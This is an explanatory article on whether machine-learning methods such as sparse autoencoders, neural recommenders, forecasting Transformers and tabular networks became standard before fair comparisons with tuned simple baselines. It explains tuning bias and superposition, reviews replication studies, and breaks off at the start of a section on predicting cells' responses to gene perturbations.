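# Do interpretability methods become standard before they beat simple baselines?

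## Baselines, defaults and the tools compared

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning in which researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers, and nobody writes its rules by hand, so researchers need tools to find out what the numbers represent. The field has adopted several such tools in turn. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect its classification, and synthesized images show what activates a chosen unit most strongly. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal state into a few components from a large learned set. Activation explainers, the newest of the four, are language models that describe another model's internal state in words. Each tool has a baseline, which is a simpler or older method that can do a similar job with fewer resources.

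A complex method can become a field's default, the one researchers try first and expect each other to use, before anyone has checked that it beats a simple one. Medicine has a similar problem. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) looked for "medical reversals", established practices that randomized trials found to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. They counted a practice as established if guidelines included it or if they could prove it was used outside clinical trials. When a trial compared two established treatments, they required the more expensive one to show a benefit. Of 3,017 randomized trials, 396 met the definition of a reversal. They acknowledge that their definition of "established" is broad, because it includes practices that only some doctors follow.

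Machine learning needs a similar definition that also accounts for timing. A method became standard prematurely if researchers widely adopted it before anyone had fairly compared it with a simpler method, and a later fair comparison found no advantage on the task they had adopted it for. A method does not qualify if it did better than a simpler method in an early fair comparison and a newer method outperformed it years later. If nobody has yet run a fair comparison, we can't say whether the method became standard prematurely.

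*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks in which the user names the concept beforehand (does this text mention dogs?) from tasks in which the user is trying to find the concept (what makes a headline popular?). A tool could lose to a baseline on one kind of task and still be useful for the other, so any comparison should specify the task.

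Four questions put the definition to work on each case:

1. What did the method's proponents promise, and for which task?
2. When did the method become the default, and by what signs?
3. Which simple method did it eventually meet, and how well had someone tuned that simple method?
4. What happened afterwards? Researchers may have dropped the method, repaired it, kept it for a narrower job or carried on as before.

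The signs in the second question include public releases of ready-made tools, benchmarks built around the method, and plain statements from people in the field. For example, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) calls sparse autoencoders "the standard tool" for finding interpretable directions in language models, even as it proposes an alternative.

### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Nearly every method has settings that a researcher must choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. To find good settings, researchers train many versions and keep the best.

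Take an invented case in which two methods are equally good. For either one, a randomly chosen configuration gives an accuracy somewhere between 70 and 80 percent, with all values equally likely. A team tries 50 configurations of its own new method and reports the best. It runs the old method once. If V is the score of a single trial, then the best of n independent trials is at most v only when every one of them is:

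P(best of n ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, based a method of reporting results on this formula. In the invented case, one trial scores 79 or less with probability 0.9, so the probability that all fifty trials do is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. The average best score is 70 + 10 × n/(n + 1), which is 75 for the single run of the old method and 79.8 for the new one. On average, the team will report a gain of almost five points even though the two methods do not differ. Repeating the study would not expose the error, because the best of the 51 draws is equally likely to be any of them and only one belongs to the baseline, so the new method comes out ahead 50 times in 51. If the baseline also gets fifty trials, the expected gap is zero.

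In practice, people usually copy a baseline's settings from an earlier paper rather than choose them at random. Those settings may suit the new task well or badly, so the false gain can be smaller or larger than in the example.

Research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, has measured how much a weak baseline can inflate reported gains. AdamW has long been the default for language models, and a series of papers reported that newer optimizers train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced much of this speedup to poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Several of the papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No rival was more than 1.4 times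 as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup was only about 1.1 times.

Giving both methods identical settings does not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, against about 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should tune and recommends comparable search budgets for the baseline and the new optimizer. It also notes that a comparison can instead be biased against a new optimizer that inherits settings suited to AdamW.

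It is harder to say how much tuning is enough. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a comparison of algorithms that learn control tasks, most of the improvement from tuning came within the first 25 to 50 trials. On continuous-control tasks, however, the ranking of the algorithms kept changing after the scores had levelled off. Dodge and colleagues gave 50 trials each to logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a convolutional neural network, which both had to grade the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy below about ten trials, and the network did above that. A claim that one method beats another therefore needs to state the tuning budget, and a baseline counts as tuned if its settings were searched as much as the new method's.

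### Activations and superposition

Most of the tools work on language models, and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model common in these experiments, the residual stream holds 2,304 numbers per token and passes through 26 layers. Researchers typically collect this data as Liu and Han did. They ran each model over ordinary documents and recorded the residual stream at a million randomly chosen token positions, which gives a table for each layer with one row per sampled token.

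The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with a thought experiment on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If you apply any invertible linear map to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that come next, the model computes the same outputs with different coordinates. So researchers look for directions, unit vectors in activation space that might each represent one concept. Neurons in other parts of the network are easier to justify inspecting one at a time, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but many still respond to several unrelated things.

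Superposition is the best-known explanation for that. The idea is that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, by writing an activation x as a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where each f is the direction of one concept and each a is the strength of that concept in the present input. Most of the strengths are zero at any moment. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The price is interference: a concept that is present shows up faintly in the readings for others. If concepts are rare they seldom collide, and the price stays low.

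Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple example in which one number stores two concepts. The number is 1 when only the first concept is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. A readout that takes positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present and cancel out. If each concept occurs independently in one of every hundred inputs, this happens in one of every ten thousand inputs, and the readout accounts for about 99 percent of the variance of each concept. The best linear readout accounts for exactly half, however rare the concepts are. A linear method can therefore score poorly on a concept even when the number encodes it.

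Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They wrote that it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. Neurons that respond to several things are weak evidence that it does. Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees can make every neuron respond to both concepts, even though the directions still don't overlap.

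### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer does hold more concepts than dimensions, a tool for finding their directions has to return more directions than dimensions too. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the larger one for this purpose. In its standard form, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out in slightly different letters, it consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

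encoder: z = ReLU(Ex + b)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over many activations

Here x is an activation with n numbers. The matrix E and the offsets b turn it into m numbers, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The result z lists how strongly each of the autoencoder's m units, called latents, is active. Each latent has a direction, which is one column of the matrix D. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, then adds the results and a constant vector c to get the reconstruction x̂.

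Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the loss small. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the strengths. The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes this second sum, so a higher λ gives more zeros in z and a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. For Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues use 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activation, and set the number active on a typical token between 80 and 320.

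Older autoencoders compressed data through a middle layer narrower than the input. Peng and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as resting on a different intuition, that a single sentence contains very few of the many concepts a whole body of text may span. The middle layer can then be very wide, as long as most of its values are zero.

The loss does not measure meaning or what the larger network does with x. Reconstruction error is a proxy metric, an easily measured score that stands in for what users want. Researchers often report it as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word "latent" to "feature" because a study has to establish that latents match the network's own concepts. The researcher chooses the number of latents, m, so it is not a count of the concepts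 in the network.

### PCA, ICA and the linear probe

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the unit vector v that maximizes

vᵀSv

where S is the covariance matrix of the activations, the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The solution is the direction of greatest variance, and each further component takes as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying perpendicular to those before it.

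Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from the model

x = As

in which s is a list of unknown independent sources and A an unknown matrix that mixes them, as a room mixes several voices into each microphone. An ICA algorithm first removes all correlations and equalizes the variances, often by means of PCA, and then searches for the rotation whose axes give the least bell-shaped distributions, so that it generally arrives at other directions than PCA does. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, explains that the method depends on this departure from the bell curve, because bell-shaped data with equal variances look the same after any rotation. In their conventional forms PCA and ICA both return at most n directions.

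A linear probe is a classifier of the form

p = σ(w·x + b)

where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit it to activations with labels, for example French or not French, and a good score on new text shows that the property is readable from the activations, though the network itself may make no use of it. Because it needs labels, a probe can only look for a concept that someone has already named. PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders need none.

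### Baselines and random controls

PCA, ICA and the linear probe can all serve as baselines for a sparse autoencoder, since a researcher could use any of them in its place on some task. A random control, by contrast, is the same analysis run where there is nothing to find, and it shows what score chance and the method alone produce.

The best-known example comes from brain imaging, where researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks, where the equivalent of the salmon is a network with the same architecture but random weights. Researchers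 can also randomize less, by resetting a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random, or using a half-trained version of the network. Each choice isolates a different possible source of an interpretability method's score.

A method can pass its random control and still lose to a simple baseline, or the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SAE detects a property with 88 percent accuracy on a trained network and 55 percent on an untrained one, while a linear probe reaches 92 percent on the trained network. The SAE detects something the network learned, but a simpler method detects it more accurately. Now suppose that a score for how easily people can describe the latents is 0.9 on both networks. We could not conclude from that score that the SAE found anything the network learned, even if every rival method scored lower.

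Researchers do not always distinguish baselines from controls. Korznikov and colleagues hold parts of an SAE at random values and call the results "baselines", but these serve as random controls, because nobody would choose such an SAE as an alternative tool.

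## Neural recommender systems against nearest neighbours and matrix factorization

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or products to show a user. Around 2015, researchers began to replace fairly simple statistical methods with neural networks. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach called deep learning the field's "method of choice". They re-ran the new methods against older ones with the original code and data, so we can answer all four questions about this case in some detail.

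### Ranking items from past choices

The usual task is top-n recommendation. The data are a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever a user chose an item. The researcher hides some of the choices, and the system ranks items using the rest. In one common test, it ranks a single hidden item among 100 random ones. The hit rate at 10 is the share of users whose hidden item lands in the top ten. When users have several hidden choices, recall measures how many of them appear in the top n.

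A nearest-neighbour method recommends items similar to those the user has already chosen. It treats two columns of the table as vectors a and b and computes

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖ + h)

The product a · b counts the users who chose both items, and the researcher chooses h, the shrink term. Suppose 100 people watched one film, 400 watched another and 80 watched both. With h = 0, the films' similarity is 80 / (10 × 20) = 0.4, while two obscure films that share their only viewer have the maximum similarity of 1. With h = 100, the first figure falls to 0.27 and the second to 0.01. Without a shrink term, the method may recommend obscure items because of one person's choices.

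Matrix factorization became the standard after the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009. It learns a vector p for each user and a vector q for each item, and scores the pair by their dot product p · q. A version from 2008 called iALS minimizes

Σ (p · q − 1)² over the observed choices + α Σ (p · q)² over all pairs + λ × (the squared lengths of all the vectors)

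The first term pulls the scores of chosen items towards 1, the second pulls every score towards 0, and the third keeps the vectors short. The researcher sets α, λ and how many numbers each vector holds. Linear models such as SLIM (2011), a third option, use regression to learn how much each item in a user's history should count towards the score of every other item.

The neural methods of 2015 to 2018 were meant to rank items more accurately. Some processed the text that describes an item, and others compressed a user's whole history with an autoencoder. The most influential was neural collaborative filtering (NCF, 2017), which replaced the dot product of p and q with a small multilayer network that learns how to combine them. Such a network can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product, so it seemed that NCF should do at least as well.

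### Re-running the neural methods

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched the proceedings of four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 long papers that proposed a deep-learning method for top-n recommendation. They asked the authors for missing code or data and waited 30 days, after which they had working code and at least one usable dataset for seven papers. They ran each neural method with its authors' data, metrics and best settings, and added several simple baselines: a list of the most popular items, nearest neighbours, and two methods based on random walks between users and items. They tried 35 configurations of each personalized baseline, using a Bayesian search, which chooses the next settings based on earlier results.

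| Neural method | Result against the tuned baselines |
|---|---|
| CDL (2015) | Behind on short lists; ahead on some data when lists ran past 100 items |
| CVAE (2017) | Always better than CDL, but behind at 50 items on every dataset |
| NCF (2017) | Behind on Pinterest; ahead on MovieLens 1M, except against SLIM |
| MCRec (2018) | Behind item-based nearest neighbours on the one dataset they could re-run |
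| CMN (2018) | Behind on two datasets; on the third, behind the list of popular items |
| SpectralCF (2018) | Behind on all three datasets with properly random test data |
| Mult-VAE (2018) | Ahead of all the simple methods by 10 to 20 percent; about level with SLIM on one metric |

Six of the seven neural methods thus failed to outperform the simple ones consistently. Two years later, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021) raised the count to 11 of 12. It added two more conferences, for a total of 26 papers, 12 of them usable. All five new methods came from IJCAI. The 2021 study also increased the tuning budget to 50 configurations and ran matrix factorization and linear models in every comparison, whereas the first study had used them only to check NCF and Mult-VAE. Nearest neighbours and similar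 methods outperformed eight of the 12 neural methods, and matrix factorization or linear models outperformed another three. Mult-VAE was again the exception, though it was clearly ahead on only one dataset.

The older methods usually took less computing time too. On MovieLens 1M, a set of a million film ratings, NCF took four hours to train, compared with four minutes for SLIM on the same machine. EASE, a linear model from 2019, took about 12 seconds and was more accurate than NCF.

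### How weak baselines pass from paper to paper

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues give three causes for what they call "phantom progress". The first is weak baselines. The CMN paper compared its method with a nearest-neighbour method that had no shrink term, and the NCF paper varied only the number of neighbours. The MCRec paper copied the settings of two baselines from earlier papers, much as the optimizer researchers did with AdamW. Several teams also used the test data to choose when to stop training, which inflated the scores of their own methods.

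The second cause is that a weak method becomes the baseline for the next paper. In the 2015 paper that introduced it, CDL outperformed an older method called collaborative topic regression. Two years later, the CVAE paper used CDL as one of its baselines, with the same datasets and test procedure, and reported an improvement. The replication confirmed that improvement. On one dataset of scientific articles that people had saved, the first 50 recommendations contained 5.4 percent of a user's articles withheld for testing with CDL and 7.7 percent with CVAE. But a nearest-neighbour method that compared both the articles' content and who had saved them found more than 18 percent. Even a perfectly tuned CDL baseline could have left this unnoticed, because the stronger competitor was not a neural method. Both neural methods did beat the nearest-neighbour method on one very sparse dataset, which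 had a single known choice per user.

NCF became much more widely used. Most of the later neural methods in the enlarged study used it as a baseline, so each could improve on NCF without evidence that it was better than SLIM.

The third cause is that results from different papers are hard to compare. The 12 usable papers relied on 18 datasets, with lists of 1 to 300 items and several ways of choosing the test data. This variety can also hide mistakes. On the MovieLens test data that SpectralCF's authors had shared, the method's recall was 50 percent higher than the best baseline's. The replicators noticed that popular items were far more common in this test set than random sampling would produce. When they drew their own random sample, SpectralCF's recall at 20 items was 0.184, against 0.291 for the best simple method and 0.185 for the list of popular items. They asked the authors about the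 discrepancy and received no explanation.

### What tuning did for the old methods

In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), a group at Google, asked how good the old methods could get. They studied a related task, predicting star ratings, on the MovieLens 10M dataset. Over five years, a series of papers had reported steady progress on this dataset, down to an error of 0.7634. Earlier authors had reported an error of 0.8197 for Bayesian matrix factorization, an older method, which ranked it among the worst. Rendle and colleagues reran it with a careful setup and got 0.7633, slightly better than every newer method. With additions that contestants had devised for the Netflix Prize a decade before, the error fell to 0.7485.

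Many of the earlier papers had reported small standard deviations and statistically significant improvements. But as Rendle and colleagues point out, a significance test measures the variation within one setup and cannot show that the setup is bad. They think the Netflix Prize produced more reliable results because it rewarded low error regardless of method. Contestants therefore kept improving plain matrix factorization, whereas researchers can rarely publish a better result for an old method.

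Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) then returned to the ranking task in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*. On a dataset of a million songs, they raised iALS's recall at 20 items from 0.211 to 0.309, while the best neural method in their comparison had 0.276. On MovieLens 20M, iALS rose to 0.395, level with Mult-VAE but behind a later autoencoder called RecVAE, at 0.414. They tuned by hand and used vectors of up to 8,192 numbers, while many papers fix the size at 64 or 128. Even the replicators had underestimated iALS. Their automated search gave it a hit rate of 0.711 on MovieLens 1M, and Rendle's group reached 0.730. Koren's involvement may have helped, since he is one of the inventors of iALS. According to the paper, most of the best scores on the two larger datasets came from the inventors of the methods.

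The same group tested NCF's central idea directly in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020), which kept NCF's datasets, loss function and sampling method but went back to the dot product. The dot-product model's hit rate was 0.729 on MovieLens 1M, against 0.709 for NCF in the replicators' run, and 0.890 against 0.878 on Pinterest.

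To find the reason, they generated random vectors, labelled each pair with its dot product plus noise, and trained a multilayer network to predict the labels. With vectors of 128 numbers and data for 128,000 simulated users, the network's error was still more than 0.02 above that of the true dot product. For comparison, Netflix Prize contestants took about a year to reduce error by 0.01. A multilayer network can in theory compute the dot product, but learning to do so may require far more data than researchers have.

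NCF therefore counts as a method that became standard prematurely. By 2020 it was the usual model for comparison in many studies. In its first fair tests, in 2019 and 2020, nearest neighbours beat it on Pinterest, SLIM beat it on MovieLens 1M, and a tuned dot product beat it on both. Mult-VAE does not count, because it had a real advantage on part of its data.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

The criticism was well known by then, but newer neural methods had much the same problems. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) examined methods that try to infer the purpose of a user's visit, such as browsing or comparing products. They could run the code for five of 13 papers, almost the same share as in 2019. Each of the five performed worse than at least one tuned traditional method. They also found that test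 data had leaked into the training data for 17,290 of the 23,566 users in one dataset.

Recommender research has more recently adopted diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data step by step and are best known for generating images. In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) re-ran the experiments from four papers published in 2023 and 2024 and compared the results with 18 baselines, with up to 50 configurations for each. For every paper, at least one baseline matched or beat the diffusion model. One diffusion model's scores varied by up to 18 percent between runs, and none of the original papers reported variance. In the published version of the study, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) count nine algorithms in these papers and find that only 25 percent of the reported results are fully reproducible.

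Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach are authors on most of these replications, so the replications are not independent. But Rendle's group separately reached similar conclusions, and so did a team led by Anelli. Benigni and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour and linear models ranked highest in that team's 2022 comparison of a dozen algorithms.

Researchers now share code more often, and the main conference on recommender systems has had a track for replication work since 2020. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) found that the track grew from two papers in its first year to 22 in 2025, partly because it began to accept other kinds of paper. They also found that its papers rely on the same few datasets and metrics as the rest of the field.

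### The case for neural recommenders

Much of the case for the neural methods comes from their critics' own papers. One objection is that the replications tune the old methods but mostly use the published settings for the new ones. Rendle and colleagues agree that newer methods might also improve with more careful tuning. In one good test of this, Shehzad and colleagues ran DGCF with its authors' settings and got a recall of 0.133 on one dataset. With settings from another team's systematic search, recall rose to 0.173, close to the 0.179 in the original paper. The best simple method still scored higher, at 0.183. Benigni and colleagues accept that their results cannot prove a method will never be competitive, but argue that whoever proposes a method has to show that it is.

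Benigni and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison, also by Anelli's team, in which some graph neural networks outperformed traditional methods on certain datasets. Neural methods can also train faster. On MovieLens 20M, Mult-VAE trained in 21 minutes, while SLIM took almost two hours.

Industry is a separate question, because companies have far more data and different constraints. A large service may have to pick from millions of items within milliseconds. For vectors of d numbers, a dot product takes about d steps per item, while NCF's network takes about d². Fast search algorithms can also find the highest dot products without scoring every item, and in 2020 Rendle and colleagues knew of none for NCF's kind of network. These are drawbacks of NCF's way of combining vectors, not of deep learning in general, since a deep network can produce the user's vector and leave the last step to a dot product.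 Google engineers described a deep neural recommender for YouTube in 2016.

We can't tell from the replications how much such systems gain from their neural networks. The replications left out any paper that used only a company's private data, and by 2019 academic researchers were commonly testing on a few hundred thousand ratings, compared with the 100 million in the Netflix Prize. The replications also measured accuracy on past choices. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite several studies in which higher accuracy of this kind did not lead to recommendations users liked better.

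## Deep models for forecasting, tables and cells against simple models

Tuned simple methods also caught up with neural networks outside recommender research. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model build baselines for published studies. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* lists recommender research alongside three other fields: long-range forecasting, prediction from tables, and prediction of how cells respond when researchers alter their genes. In all four fields, an early comparison favoured the simple method, but later results differed between fields.

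### Long-range forecasting

A forecaster receives the last L values of a series, such as hourly electricity use, and predicts the next T. In the long-range version, T can be 720 hours, or 30 days. From 2019 on, researchers adapted the Transformer to this task. They hoped that its attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, would pick up distant patterns. The paper introducing one such model, Informer, won a best-paper award at a leading conference in 2021, and Autoformer, Pyraformer and FEDformer soon followed.

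Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, noticed a flaw in the comparisons behind these models. The older methods in them forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast back in as input, so their errors piled up. The recent Transformers forecast all T steps at once. Zeng and colleagues suspected that this accounted for much of the gain, and tested the simplest method that does the same:

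x̂ = Wx

Here x holds the L past values and W is a T × L table of weights, so each of the T future values is a weighted sum of the past ones. All the series in a dataset share one W. The paper also tests two variants that are still linear in x. NLinear subtracts the last observed value from the input and adds it back to the forecast. DLinear splits the input into a moving average and a remainder and gives each its own weights.

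They compared these with five Transformers on nine datasets. The table gives the mean squared error for some of them when forecasting 96 steps ahead.

| Dataset | Best linear variant | Best Transformer | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
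| Transformer temperature (ETTh1) | 0.374 | 0.376 | 1.295 |

The last dataset records the temperature of electrical transformers. DLinear had about 140,000 weights and took 0.4 milliseconds per forecast, compared with 20.7 million weights and 40.5 milliseconds for FEDformer.

A linear map does well here because trends and cycles follow linear rules. A straight line satisfies x(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1), and a wave of frequency ω satisfies x(t+1) = 2cos(ω)x(t) − x(t−1). A sum of a trend and several waves satisfies a longer rule of the same form. Applying the rule repeatedly gives forecasts further ahead. Each forecast is still a weighted sum of the observed values, so its weights can form a row of W. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) confirms in theory and experiment that linear maps learn periodic patterns. It also finds that they struggle with non-periodic series and with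 datasets whose series have different periods.

The comparison was not entirely even, because Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models 336 past steps and the Transformers 96. In hourly data, 336 steps cover two weeks and 96 cover four days, so only the linear models' inputs included a repeated weekly cycle. The researchers justified the choice by showing that the Transformers' errors stayed level or rose with longer inputs. But they also report results for the plain linear model with 96 past steps on two datasets. On ETTh1, FEDformer had lower error at all four forecast lengths, with 0.376 against 0.400 at the shortest. On exchange rates, the linear model still won easily, though repeating the last value did as well as the best linear variant when forecasting 96 steps ahead. The exchange-rate result therefore reveals a weakness in the Transformers more than a strength in the linear map.

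Zeng and colleagues found the source of that weakness in other experiments. When they shuffled the past exchange rates into random order, the linear model's error rose by 27 percent on average, while FEDformer's hardly changed, apparently because FEDformer had been making little use of their order. They also removed parts of Informer in stages. Its error on exchange rates fell from 0.847 for the full model to 0.173 with only its embedding and linear layers, and to 0.084 with a single linear layer.

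Within months, *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) responded with PatchTST, a Transformer whose tokens are short stretches of a series instead of single time steps. Like the linear models, it processes each series separately. With the same 336 past steps, its error on Traffic was 0.367, against 0.410 for the linear models, and on ETTh1 the two were level. So attention could help, at least on the larger datasets, once researchers changed its inputs.

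In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took three forecasting models built around a pretrained language model and removed the language model or replaced it with a basic attention layer. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in most cases.

Models pretrained on time series have a better record. Chronos, which Ansari, Stella and colleagues at Amazon released in 2024, converts values into a fixed vocabulary of tokens and is trained on many datasets to predict the next token. On datasets outside its training data, it performed about as well as models trained specifically on them, and occasionally better. By late 2025, pretrained models held the top places on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 23 datasets from seven domains.

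This doesn't settle which method is best on the datasets Zeng and colleagues used. In *There are No Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets and found that small changes in the setup or the metric changed which model performed best. The Transformers of 2021 and 2022 became standard prematurely, in the sense used here. The linear model is still a baseline that new forecasting models have to beat, but a good Transformer can beat it.

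### Prediction from tables

In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a different kind of fact about it. The task is to predict one column from the others. Practitioners already mostly used the simpler method, ensembles of decision trees, and neural networks were the proposed alternative.

A decision tree sorts rows by a series of thresholds (income above 40,000, age below 30) and predicts one constant for each resulting group. Boosting adds up many small trees:

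F(x) = η f₁(x) + η f₂(x) + … + η f_M(x)

Each new tree f is fitted to the errors that remain after summing the previous trees, and η, a number below 1, limits how much each tree contributes. XGBoost is a popular implementation. A random forest instead averages trees grown on random samples of the data.

By 2022 many papers had proposed neural networks for tables, and most reported matching or beating tree-based models. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tested this on 45 datasets, with at most 10,000 training rows in the main comparison. They compared three tree ensembles with four neural networks, including two Transformers that had done well in earlier comparisons. For each method, they tried about 400 random configurations per dataset, starting with the default settings. To measure the effect of the amount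 of tuning, they reshuffled the order of the trials 15 times and recorded the test score of the best configuration found after each number of trials, similar to what Dodge and colleagues had done for text classifiers.

The trees were ahead at every budget. Restricting the data to numerical columns narrowed the gap but did not close it. Both kinds of model got the same number of trials, which if anything favoured the networks, since a trial usually takes longer for a neural network. The selection of datasets may have widened the gap somewhat, because Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded data with missing values and datasets on which a linear model came within 5 percent of both a neural network and a tree ensemble.

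They then altered the data to find out why the trees won. Smoothing the training labels, so that similar rows had similar values, cut the trees' accuracy sharply and barely affected the networks. This suggests the real relationships contain jumps and irregularities that the trees learned and the networks missed. Useless columns also hurt ordinary networks more than trees. A boosted ensemble lost little accuracy when they removed up to half the columns, so many columns carried little information.

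Another cause was that ordinary neural networks are largely insensitive to rotation, meaning they learn about equally well if you replace the columns with mixtures of them, because the first layer can undo the mixing. This is a disadvantage in a table, where age and income mean something separately and their mixtures usually don't. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it uses the meaningful columns from the start.

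None of this proved that a neural network could not do better. TabPFN took a different approach, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022 and scaled up in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). A foundation model is a large network that researchers pretrain on broad data and then apply to many tasks. TabPFN is a Transformer trained on about 130 million artificial tables. For each one, a program draws a random mechanism that links the columns, generates rows from it and hides some of the answers. The network reads the remaining rows D and a new row x, and training minimizes

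−log q(y | x, D)

where q is the probability it gives to the hidden answer y. The best possible q is an average over all the mechanisms t that could have produced the table, each weighted by how well it fits the rows seen:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

The network needs no further training to work on a real table. It takes the labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels in one pass. Some of the artificial mechanisms contain decision trees, so pretraining includes abrupt patterns that depend on one column at a time, which earlier networks had trouble learning from a few thousand rows.

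The 2022 version of TabPFN handled only about 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical columns. McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, compared 19 methods on 176 datasets and found that TabPFN had the best average performance, even when they gave it a random sample of 3,000 rows from larger tables. They also found that on many datasets, lightly tuning the boosted trees mattered more than choosing between trees and networks. The 2025 version of TabPFN handled up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods, which Hollmann and colleagues had tuned for four hours.

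That covers the table sizes on which trees had won in 2022. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. Pretrained models excelled on the smaller tables, and boosted trees were still strong contenders overall. Two of TabArena's authors had also worked on TabPFN. In November 2025 the company behind TabPFN released TabPFN-2.5, for tables of up to 50,000 rows. Grinsztajn, whose study had put trees ahead three years earlier, was the lead author of its technical report. The report's most striking figure is a 100 percent win rate against XGBoost on smaller classification datasets, but XGBoost was run with default settings rather than tuned. The report also puts TabPFN-2.5 well ahead of tuned trees on TabArena.

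So trees did outperform neural networks, but only temporarily. Most practitioners had waited to adopt neural networks, so the networks did not become the default prematurely. Trees still have advantages on very large tables and where predictions must use little compute, since TabPFN has to process the training rows to make a prediction, while a tree ensemble only has to check the input against its thresholds.

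### How cells respond to altered genes

Biologists can use CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to switch individual genes on or off in thousands of cells. They then count the RNA in each cell to measure how active every other gene is. Averaging the cells with the same alteration, or perturbation, gives a vector y with one number per gene, usually on a log scale. There are too many combinations of genes to test them all, so a model that could predict y for untried perturbations would save much laboratory work.

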